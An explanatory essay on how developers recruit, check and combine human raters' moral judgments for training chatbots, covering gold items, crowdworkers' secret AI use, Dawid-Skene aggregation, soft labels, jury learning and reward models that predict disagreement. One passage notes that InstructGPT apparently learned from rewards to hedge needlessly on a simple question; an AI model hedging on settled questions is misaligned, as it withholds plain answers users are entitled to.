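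This also changes what the developer learns from the people who remain. Suppose 100 equally careful people apply, of whom 70 accept the lie and 30 reject it. About 65 of the 70 pass, but only 13 of the 30, so 83% of the hired raters accept the lie. Two of these raters would agree about the lie 72% of the time, compared with 58% for two applicants. A reward model trained on the hired raters' labels would learn a gap of 1.6 between the two answers instead of 0.85. The developer's agreement figures would improve, but they wouldn't show that the test had selected raters for their opinion.

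In prescriptive labelling, a developer may have good reason to remove people who won't follow its standard. But the instructions then have to state that standard, since applicants can't be blamed for failing to guess it.

For descriptive labelling, the developer could restrict gold items to cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as tormenting a cat for fun. A wrong answer is then good evidence of carelessness. However, a rater who skims can get these items right and still miss the detail that matters in a difficult case. A team may also mistake its own customs for universal ones. Delphi's raters were mostly American, and Delphi classed eating with the left hand in India as normal. A developer should test its gold items on careful people from different backgrounds before using them to reject anyone.

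Comprehension questions check whether a rater has read an item properly without asking for a moral view. For the two answers to the daughter, the developer could ask whether the dog is alive and which answer recommends telling the truth. Anyone who gets these wrong hasn't read the item properly, whichever answer they prefer. The questions should come after the rater has chosen an answer, because asking about the dead dog first might make the lie seem worse. A correct response shows that the rater took in the facts, though she may still have chosen without thinking about them.

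Developers can check raters' consistency without an answer key by showing the same pair of answers again with their positions swapped. This catches raters who always click on the left, because they contradict themselves, but it misses those who always pick the longer answer. A conscientious rater who is torn between honesty and kindness may also contradict herself, so it is safer to remove people for contradictions on clear cases than on hard ones.

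A careful and consistent rater with appalling moral views would pass all of these checks. A developer that wants to exclude her has to judge her views unacceptable, and it should say so openly instead of calling the exclusion quality control.

### How the question is put

A developer can also change the labels by giving the same raters different instructions. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, raters with detailed guidelines agreed far more than those who gave their own views or had only a short definition. All 200 posts were ones on which three raters had split two to one in an older dataset, so agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher. The researchers also put ten men and ten women in each group because they expected that mix to produce more disagreement.

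Röttger and colleagues also told people giving their own views to ignore whether others would find a post hateful, and told people with detailed guidelines to ignore their own feelings. People with the short definition got no such instruction, so the guidelines may not explain all of the difference between that group and the one with detailed guidelines. The researchers assigned people to groups at random and paid everyone at least £16 an hour, so differences in skill or pay are unlikely to explain the result.

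Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested a different change of wording. They invented a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of crowdworkers saw a photo or a comment and recorded whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. If a person ticked any of the three, the researchers counted that as a breach. The other group saw the rule and decided whether the item broke it. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 people from each group judged each one.

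In theory, the two methods should give the same result. In practice, the factual questions produced more breaches under all four rules:

| Rule | How much more often factual labels implied a breach |
|---|---|
| Clothing, comments | Less than 8 percentage points |
| Meals, dogs | 15 to 20 percentage points |

The researchers gave a third group the factual questions and told them what the labels were for, such as judging whether a meal was healthy and wholesome. This group's labels still differed from direct judgments of the rule, so the gap didn't arise just because the second group knew the purpose.

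Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Wrongly calling a skirt short is only a mistaken description, but wrongly saying that its wearer broke the dress code could harm her. Part of the gap may also be arithmetic. Someone who wrongly ticks each of three features 5% of the time will report at least one false breach 14% of the time, whereas the direct question gives them only one chance to err. The researchers point out that people who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. But those people were choosing features to justify their verdict, so anyone who had found no breach had little reason to tick any.

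The difference carried over into trained models. Models trained on the factual labels found breaches where people judging the rule directly didn't. They were also less accurate at predicting those direct judgments, by about as much as if the researchers had corrupted 20 to 40% of the labels or thrown away at least half the training data. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether the direct judgments are the right standard, since someone could argue that people should establish the facts first and then apply the rule strictly.

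Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines have this problem too. Their raters judged whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. Balagopalan and colleagues class that as a factual question because the raters didn't have to decide whether the post broke a platform's policy.

So in ethics tasks, a developer can't safely infer moral verdicts from factual labels. Nearly everyone would agree that answer A advises the daughter to say something false, but some of them might deny that it breaks a rule against encouraging deception, because they take the rule to be about fraud. Delphi's team made this kind of inference when it took posts that raters had marked as offensive and labelled saying them "bad".

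### Secret use of AI

Raters who copy a chatbot's answers may pass the gold items and look very consistent. Unlike raters who openly use an AI judge's suggestions, they also lead the developer to believe that the labels are independent human judgments.

The best-known estimate of how often crowdworkers use AI comes from a writing task. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West had 44 Mechanical Turk workers summarise medical abstracts for their paper *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They recorded typing and pasting, and trained a program to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human ones. The program classed 21 of the 46 summaries as AI-written at its normal threshold and 15 at a stricter one, which gives the published range of 33 to 46%. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 20 to 61%. The program classed all five summaries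 that people had typed without pasting as human, so it probably didn't often mistake human summaries for AI-written ones.

Summarising a medical paper is hard work that a chatbot can do easily, so workers have a reason to use one. Raters have less reason to do so when choosing between two answers, which takes one click. The estimate of chatbot use for summarising therefore doesn't carry over to preference comparisons.

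A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated AI use at about 30% when the researchers gave no instructions about it. Asking people not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. But summaries from people who were asked not to use AI contained fewer of the essential keywords.

In the more recent *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed crowdworkers using AI. Because one case was enough to count, this doesn't show how many crowdworkers cheat. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, so some of the others may have missed it. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually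 fast work. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

When a rater only clicks on A or B, there is no writing style to help show whether they used an AI model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing raters with one another while accounting for the answers a model would give. If the model prefers A in 100 cases and two raters tend to choose B in the same few, both raters have probably noticed something the model missed. Two raters who copy the model will also agree with each other, but their agreement disappears once the developer accounts for the model's answers. On moral questions, this method could wrongly cast suspicion on an honest rater whose views happen to match the model's.

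Raters can easily get round measures meant to stop them from using AI. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, the researchers banned AI use, blocked known AI agents that operate a web browser, and flagged people who selected and copied text. They concede that no procedure can rule out AI use completely. A rater could still photograph the screen with a phone and give the image to an AI.

Two articles from September 2026 on the news site 404 Media describe the problem among people who help train ChatGPT. The first, about an OpenAI programme called Project Lily, is based on leaked instruction guides, internal messages and real users' prompts, and on an anonymous source who works with the prompts. Cox reports that contractors read a user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and criticise several answers. A reviewer can also use the summary to check whether the rater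 understood the request. One guide calls for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", which leaves raters to decide for themselves how warm a reply to the daughter should be.

OpenAI told 404 Media that it filters out personal information before contractors see a conversation, and acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

The following week, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for secretly using AI. The report draws on more leaked documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors, two of whom said that people had lost work over it. One contractor admitted using AI and supplied what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said on the record that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that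 it removes anyone it catches. The number of people dismissed is not public. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but nobody has confirmed this.

A leaked guide told reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a rater's work and not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable. It also told them not to explain why they suspected a rater, since explaining would make AI use easier to hide. That may well be true, but withholding the reason also makes it hard for an innocent rater to defend herself.

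A fourth anonymous contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Gold and repeated items should eventually expose random choices. Deliberate sabotage is harder to detect on moral questions, because a saboteur can answer the obvious items correctly and pass off bad answers to the rest as disagreement.

### Pay, time limits and vague instructions

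The contractor who admitted using AI said they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Poor working conditions could plausibly lead to poor labels, and many raters complain about both. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the trade union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. The median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Among workers with a target time per task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

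These are workers' own accounts, collected by organisations that campaign for better conditions. The report concludes that workers' lack of control over their work makes AI systems riskier, but a survey of workers can't show how accurate their labels were. The survey also doesn't describe everyone who trains AI. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for specialists such as lawyers and programmers, though their work is insecure too.

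Evidence that pay affects quality is mostly indirect. Munir and colleagues cite studies in which volunteers often labelled specialised material more accurately than paid workers. They attribute this to the volunteers' motivation, but volunteers may also know more about the subject. Anthropic's researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where they paid per task. They didn't assign people to the two platforms at random, so differences between the workers could explain the result. A reasonable wage isn't enough to prevent cheating. Veselovsky and colleagues paid an estimated $15 an hour, and probably a third or more of the summaries came from AI.

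The evidence on vague instructions is stronger than the evidence on pay, because Röttger and colleagues changed only the instructions and saw a large effect on agreement. A comparable experiment on pay would randomly assign raters to hourly or per-task pay, or to longer or shorter time limits. For moral questions, the researchers could then compare how often raters in each group misunderstood a case or changed their answer to the same case. This would measure how careful the raters were without assuming which moral answer is right.

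## How should conflicting ratings be combined?

Developers who collect several labels for the same item usually keep the one that most raters chose. This works well when each rater is right more often than wrong. If five independent raters are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least three of them are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k}\approx 0.84$$

so the majority does better than any one member. Below 50%, voting makes things worse. If the raters are each right 45% of the time, a majority of five is right 41% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 16%.

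These figures assume that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose misleading wording leads all five raters to the wrong answer on 20% of the items, and each is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 79% of the time, and adding more raters could not raise that above 80%. On moral items, raters may share mistakes because they grew up with the same customs or read the same vague instructions.

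The figures also apply only if each item has a correct answer. On the daughter's question about the dead dog, the developer has no answer to check the raters against. Even a developer who believes a correct answer exists can't tell whether the raters are right 70% or 45% of the time, or therefore whether voting helps or hurts. Voting reliably identifies only the more common opinion among these raters, not whether that opinion should decide.

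### Giving some raters more weight

A majority vote counts careful and careless raters equally. According to *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023), majority voting can work quite well when most raters are accurate and about equally so. When some raters are much better than others, the developer wants to give them more weight but has to identify them without an answer key.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a solution for errors in patients' records. Their method estimates each person's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers. In a simple version, it works like this:

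1. Take the majority's label on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each rater's reliability from how often they match the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the more reliable raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) writes the two alternating steps as

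$$\bar y_i=\arg\max_{y_i}\,p(y_i)\prod_{j}p(z_{ij}\mid y_i,\bar w_j),\qquad \bar w_j=\arg\max_{w_j}\,p(w_j)\prod_{i}p(z_{ij}\mid \bar y_i,w_j)$$

where $z_{ij}$ is rater *j*'s label on item *i*, $y_i$ the item's true answer and $w_j$ the rater's reliability. The formula on the left finds the answer that best explains the labels if the reliabilities are correct, and the formula on the right finds the reliabilities that best explain the labels if the answers are correct.

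Suppose a rater with an estimated reliability of 90% calls an action wrong, two raters at 60% call it acceptable, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The chance of these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the action is wrong and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is acceptable. The probability that it is wrong is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, although the majority chose "acceptable". When the method next updates the reliabilities, it credits the first rater with 0.8 of a correct answer for this item and the other two with 0.2 each.

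The full method estimates separate error rates for each possible answer. If a rater labels almost everything "wrong", that label is weak evidence, but her rare "acceptable" is strong evidence. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes two well-known related methods, GLAD and MACE. GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is. MACE assumes that on any item a rater either gives the true answer or is spamming, which means clicking without judging the item.

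These methods can help considerably when the questions have true answers. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested Dawid and Skene's method on simulated raters, some of whom were adversarial. With three to seven votes per item, it was six to seven percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. Without adversarial raters, the advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points.

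The estimates can also be too extreme. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* notes that the usual fitting method often gives error rates of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in the original paper. If a rater's estimated rate for a certain mistake is 0, no number of other raters can outvote her on that point.

### How a consistent minority becomes "unreliable"

Without an answer key, the method has to infer each rater's reliability from their agreement with other raters. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* calls this "a popularity contest for labels".

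Suppose ten raters judge 100 items, 20 of which set honesty against kindness. On those 20, seven raters always choose kindness and three always choose honesty. On the other 80, each rater is right 90% of the time. The method treats kindness as the correct answer on the 20 contested items, so each of the seven scores about 92 out of 100 and each of the three scores about 72.

With those reliabilities, the method gives a probability above 99.999% that the daughter should tell the kind lie, even though three people in ten disagree. The reliabilities also distort the results on ordinary items, which all ten people judge equally well. If one of the seven and one of the three disagree about such an item, the method gives the first person's answer an 82% probability of being correct.

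Munir and colleagues call this the "noisy sensor" fallacy, in which a statistical model treats a real difference of opinion as error. The method assumes that one of the answers is correct and that agreement will reveal it, so it can't provide evidence for either assumption. The arithmetic is sound, and if kindness is the right answer in all 20 cases, the three raters really are less reliable.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers use such scores to remove raters. They needed data that still included known spammers, and only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable. One was the part of DICES with 123 raters, including 19 whom the original researchers had removed for poor work. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 marked as spammers. They ranked the raters by MACE, by average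 kappa with the others, and by CrowdTruth, an agreement-based score that makes some allowance for ambiguous items. They then removed the lowest-ranked raters.

The scores were useful only for removing a few people. On DICES, MACE and kappa were best at identifying spammers when they removed the bottom 2 to 4%. On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. Removing more than about 5% of people moved the average label away from that of the honest raters under every method, because it removed people who disagreed. Most spammers looked just like honest raters. The ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, which can produce high agreement with the majority if that answer is common.

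The spammer labels are uncertain. For DICES, the original researchers suspected people partly because they disagreed often. That should have made the task easier for agreement-based methods, so their poor results are stronger evidence against them.

### Training on the split

The developer can record a soft label, such as 70% for the kind lie and 30% for the truth, instead of choosing a single answer. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that a developer can get soft labels by counting votes or by asking each rater for a probability.

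Training on a soft label has the same effect as keeping all ten labels. The model does best by giving the lie a 70% probability, whereas training on only the majority's label pushes it towards certainty.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two kinds of training on three datasets. The text models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another or how polite a message is, and the image model had to name what a picture shows. None of the tasks was moral. The distance from the raters' split is the KL divergence, where 0 is a perfect match:

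| Task | Raters per item | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, soft label | Distance, majority label | Distance, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Ambiguous images | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels brought the models closer to the raters' split on every task without a clear loss of accuracy. Singh and colleagues report an average improvement in distance of 32%, but the figures in the table imply reductions of 13%, 16% and 32%, or about 20% on average. On the inference task, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak.

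Some of the gain may not come from the raters' disagreement. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that the experiment had no comparison with label smoothing, which makes a model less certain by shifting a little probability to the other answers on every item, whether or not people disagreed. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) made a tougher comparison on ratings of how severe cyberbullying was. A model trained on the raters' split beat a matching model, trained without the split but with its probabilities adjusted afterwards, by only about 0.009 in Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities.

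A soft label from a few raters is also a poor estimate of how people divide. If 70% of people prefer the lie, three randomly chosen raters will be unanimous 37% of the time. Even a seven-to-three split among ten raters is consistent with a population share of anywhere from about 40% to 90%. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, where comments had only a few labels each, trained models predicted a held-out rater's label better than the split among the comment's other raters did (Brier scores of 0.49 and 0.61, where lower is better). Models can do this because they also learn from similar comments.

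Developers who train on soft labels also have to change how they test the model. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* gives an example in which people split 62–25–13 over three answers. If a model assigns the leading answer a probability of 62%, the usual calibration test marks it as underconfident, because the test treats the majority's answer as the only correct one.

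### Choosing a jury

A soft label records how many people disagreed, but not who they were. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed modelling each rater separately and letting the developer choose whose predicted votes count.

The data were 107,620 social media comments, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The system combines the text of a new comment with what it has learned about each rater and the groups they belong to, and predicts the score each rater would give. The developer then specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The program draws 100 juries that fit this description, averages the predicted scores within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages.

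On the five-point scale, jury learning predicted individual raters' scores with an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction per comment. A version that knew only the raters' groups had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The standard classifier's error was much higher for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), while jury learning's was about the same for both (0.65 and 0.62). In predicting the average score of ten actual raters, jury learning was off by 0.27 and the standard classifier by 0.41.

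Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-White members was 2.9 times that among the dataset's raters. On average, these juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, mostly the more divisive ones. The jury verdicts came from a different kind of model than the standard classifier, so some of the differences may be due to better prediction rather than the choice of jurors.

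For the daughter's question, suppose that 80% of people who care for a relative with dementia would accept the lie, but only 40% of people recently diagnosed with dementia would. A jury with six seats for each group would accept it by 60% to 40%. With two carers and ten people with a diagnosis, only 47% would accept it, so the jury would reject the lie. The program can search for the smallest change of seats that reverses a verdict, which shows how sensitive the verdict is to the jury's makeup, but it can't determine which jury is right. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and recommend that developers make their juries public.

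The program also has to predict what the jurors would have said, because they never see the new case. In this study, most of them had rated only about 20 comments. The study didn't test whether so few labels are enough to predict a person's answers to moral dilemmas.

### Reward models that predict a spread

A standard reward model trained on all ten labels can also match the split on the daughter's question. But *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that, on new questions, standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. A reward model trained on combined scores put its preferred answer 1.57 points ahead when raters agreed and 1.34 points ahead when they strongly disagreed.

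Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the score of answer A follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and likewise for B. The difference between the two scores then follows

$$r_A-r_B\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\;\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

where $\rho$ allows for raters who judge similar answers alike. A difference under 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training fits these predictions to the preferences that raters actually recorded, including how strong they were.

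Modelling the distribution of rating differences can separate near-indifference from strong disagreement, which look the same to an ordinary reward model. If the average difference is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.19, 70% of the distribution lies on A's side, but 98% of raters would call the pair a tie. If the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.9, 70% still lies on A's side, but 40% of raters strongly prefer A and 9% strongly prefer B.

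Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 500 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2 and 500 from MultiPref, which has four human labels per pair. They used AUC to measure how well a model distinguishes pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref: predicts raters' choices | MultiPref: detects division (AUC) | HelpSteer2: predicts raters' choices | HelpSteer2: detects division (AUC) |
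|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Standard, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probabilities for scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The standard models couldn't detect when raters disagreed, even when they learned from every label. The new ones could to some extent, and the version with a mean and a spread lost no accuracy. Still, an AUC of 0.65 is too low for a developer to rely on the model alone to decide which questions are contested. Most of the disagreements in these datasets were about things like length and format, so the models may do better or worse on moral disagreements.

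Like standard reward models, AI judges often pick a winner even when raters disagree. On MultiPref, an AI judge picked a winner in 76% of strongly divided pairs, compared with 73% of pairs on which raters agreed.

### Pooling the judgments of several models

Developers can apply the same methods to AI judges. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, pooled four language models' moral ratings of 42,501 dilemmas from Reddit. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, scored each dilemma from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable) under five moral theories, such as utilitarianism. The researchers extended Dawid and Skene's method to these scores. They estimated the average and spread of each model's scores separately for acceptable and unacceptable cases, and gave more weight to models whose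 scores clearly separated the two.

To test the method, they added a fake model that gave every dilemma a 0 or a 1 at random. The figures show how well each model matched the pooled verdict (F1, as a percentage) under two of the theories:

| | Justice, plain average | Justice, weighted | Utilitarianism, plain average | Utilitarianism, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | 81 | 56 | 79 | 47 |
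| GPT-4o mini | 75 | 89 | 59 | 78 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66 | 76 | 62 | 78 |

With a plain average, the random model matched the pooled verdict better than any real model did. The real models mostly gave scores near the middle of the scale. If four models score a dilemma at 0.5, a random 1 raises the average to 0.6 and a random 0 lowers it to 0.4, so the random model's score determines the verdict. With the weighted method, adding the random model changed the real models' figures by less than 0.1 points.

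This method handles random answers easily because they don't agree with anything. If three of the four models shared a bias, the method would treat their agreement as a sign of reliability, just as it does when a majority of human raters share one. Yuan and colleagues say they are looking for a coherent point of reference, not moral truth. Resistance to random noise shows that the result is stable, but not that it is good.

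They also compared the models' pooled verdicts with human ratings of 400 dilemmas. The two matched on 56% of dilemmas judged by duties and rules and on 61% judged by overall benefit. On the cases that people found totally moral or totally immoral, they matched 68% and 78% of the time. In one dilemma, someone traded in the games console they had given their nephews, who were neglecting school. Two groups of ten people, one Asian and one European, found this acceptable, but the pooled models did not. Developers have since replaced these models, so newer ones may match people better.

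### What a model learns from a 70–30 split

Each method would teach a model something different from the ten raters' labels on the daughter's question:

| Method | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | The kind lie is the better answer |
| Dawid–Skene, with every rater at 70% reliability | The kind lie is correct with a probability of 97% |
| Soft label | 70% for the lie, 30% for the truth |
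| Jury learning | 60% or 47% for the lie, depending on who fills the seats |
| Reward model with a spread | The lie scores higher on average, by about half a standard deviation |

The 97% in the second row is the probability that the lie is the correct answer, assuming that a correct answer exists and that the raters err independently. It doesn't mean that 97% of people would accept the lie.

None of these methods alone makes a chatbot tell users that people disagree. A chatbot that reproduces the 70–30 split exactly might recommend the lie to seven daughters and the truth to three, giving each a single confident answer. To change this, the developer has to train the chatbot on answers that mention the disagreement, or give it the predicted split when it writes. The developer must also check that its AI judge doesn't penalise such answers.

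A chatbot should mention disagreement only when there is good evidence of it. If 5% of labels are slips, at least one of ten raters will dissent by accident on 40% of items, but three or more will do so on only about 1%. One dissenting label is therefore weak evidence that people disagree, while three are fairly strong evidence. The disagreement should also be one that would remain if the raters were better informed. If the three raters would accept the lie once they knew that the mother forgets within minutes, the chatbot should ask how far her illness has progressed instead of reporting a controversy. Training should not reward the chatbot for mentioning disagreement on every question, including whether it is wrong to torment a cat for fun. InstructGPT seems to have learned from similar rewards to hedge on a question about a cannonball and a pumpkin.

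The daughter's question passes these tests if the three raters knew the facts and still objected. The chatbot could then recommend the kind lie, add that many people would think it wrong to deceive her mother even about this, and explain why. It shouldn't tell her that 70% of people agree with its advice, because ten raters are too few for a figure that precise.

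## Why should a crowd's judgment count?

A developer can combine the ten labels on the daughter's question in several ways, but it also needs a reason to care what ten strangers think about lying to her mother. Coyne describes three possible reasons. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, in which case their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if that decision is wrong.

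The difference matters most when the designers disagree with the raters. Suppose the designers think the daughter should tell the truth about the dog, and seven of ten raters choose the kind lie. If the raters' job was to extend the designers' judgment, the seven got it wrong and the designers can overrule them. If the designers wanted evidence, they now have some reason to think they are mistaken, or at least that much of the public disagrees with them. If the raters have authority, the designers have to accept the lie, as a voter has to accept an election result she thinks is foolish.

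### Hiring, asking, checking and combining

Each role calls for different people and a different procedure. Coyne's recommendations are roughly these:

| Role of the raters | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who tend to judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Gold items, inter-rater agreement | Majority vote |
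| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Inter-rater agreement | Usually a majority vote |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold items nor agreement | Keep the split, as a soft label does |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to say this? | Neither gold items nor agreement | Whatever is fair, which needs its own argument |

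Coyne advises against gold items and agreement scores in the last two rows because people who represent a divided public ought to disagree. A developer can still use comprehension questions and attention checks in those rows.

He treats majority rule as a starting point for raters with authority. People who lose a vote have more reason to accept the result if they can expect to win on other issues. That condition can easily fail in ethics tasks. If three raters always put honesty first and seven always put kindness first, the three lose whenever honesty and kindness conflict.

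Some roles for a crowd's judgment are incompatible. A developer that removes people for disagreeing with its gold items can't also claim that the public decided. Coyne warns that such a claim could shift blame for harmful answers away from the company, even though the company kept control. Evidence and authority are more compatible. People may accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get the facts right and because a court chose the jurors at random.

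Coyne also criticises InstructGPT's researchers for mixing roles, because they aligned the model to their own preferences but asked applicants which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise. This seems too harsh. Designers may want raters to notice offence that the designers themselves would miss, and Coyne allows elsewhere that designers can aim at a standard beyond their own opinions.

Which role suits a moral question depends on whether it has an answer independent of anyone's opinion. Coyne thinks when reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter, raters can't supply evidence, so either the designers or a body with authority has to decide. But philosophers disagree about which moral questions lack such a standard. A developer who believes there is a correct answer about the lie should look for the people most likely to know it. They may include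 carers and people with early dementia, since people in a situation often notice harms that outsiders overlook. Coyne says a wide range of raters matters more for this purpose than a sample that mirrors the population.

### Separating the parts of a rating

Coyne mainly recommends that developers stop asking for one overall preference, split each rating into parts, and collect labels for each part from the people suited to judge it. He would leave tone mostly to the company, ask a representative sample what counts as offensive, and ask people with relevant knowledge whether a claim about medication is true. He wants binding public input on political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Although the election had a winner, whether a chatbot should refuse to name him is a question about democratic legitimacy.

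For the daughter's question, a dementia nurse could judge whether the mother is likely to grieve again each time she hears that the dog is dead. A sample of the public could say whether answer B sounds like a lecture, and the company could decide how warm its chatbot should be. Whether a chatbot should ever advise someone to deceive a confused parent would remain a separate question. Asking these questions separately would let a rater who dislikes B's tone but objects to the lie record both views, which a single click on A or B doesn't allow.

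Separate labels cost more, and the developer still has to weigh them against one another. With Sparrow's ranking formula, either answer to the daughter could rank higher, depending on how much weight one broken rule received. Coyne replies that any single reward already contains such weights, and that a developer can also ask whether designers, evidence or the public should set them. Both points are correct, but they leave open who should set the weights.

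### Do paid raters have authority?

Coyne doesn't think being hired gives a single rater any authority. A group might gain authority, but only if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agrees, at least implicitly, to be bound by them.

The best-documented projects didn't meet the condition about selection. OpenAI chose its contractors partly for agreeing with the researchers, a few crowdworkers supplied most of Anthropic's early data, and Delphi's raters were mostly educated, white Americans.

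There is also little sign that developers agree to be bound by raters' judgments. Coyne considers the objection that raters answer to the developer and so can't have authority over it. He points out that governments create agencies to make decisions independently of them. But an agency is independent only if the government can't dismiss its members for an unwelcome decision, and crowdworkers have no such protection.

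Raters also rarely know what they are deciding. A rater might choose a response that recommends lying to someone with dementia only because the other response was preachy. That doesn't mean she agreed that chatbots should recommend such lies. To exercise authority over that question, she would need to know that she was being asked it and how the developer would use her answer.

Coyne classes jury learning as an example of authority because it makes explicit the choice of whose views count. But it isn't a good example by his own conditions, because moderators chose the makeup of the juries and a program predicted the votes of people who never saw the comment being judged. So in practice, paid raters extend the designers' judgment or supply evidence.

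### Grading the reasons instead of the verdict

If a developer wants evidence, moral philosophers may be a better source than crowdworkers, but this is hard to test by comparing verdicts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that where reasonable people disagree, there is often no single correct verdict to score against. They surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. In 52, researchers scored models' judgments against a reference answer from crowds, experts or another source. Researchers assessed whether a judgment was reasonable in only ten papers.

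*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore grades a model's reasoning against criteria written by experts. The 53 experts had a doctorate or professional experience related to moral philosophy. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and weighted them from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A second expert reviewed the list, and an AI judge then checked the model's reasoning against each criterion. In one dilemma, someone must decide whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In the dementia case, a criterion might give credit for noticing that the mother could ask again within minutes, whichever answer the model recommends.

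The 2025 models in the study satisfied 72 to 86% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 27 to 65% of those about weighing considerations against one another. A model's size and its skill at mathematics or programming didn't predict its scores.

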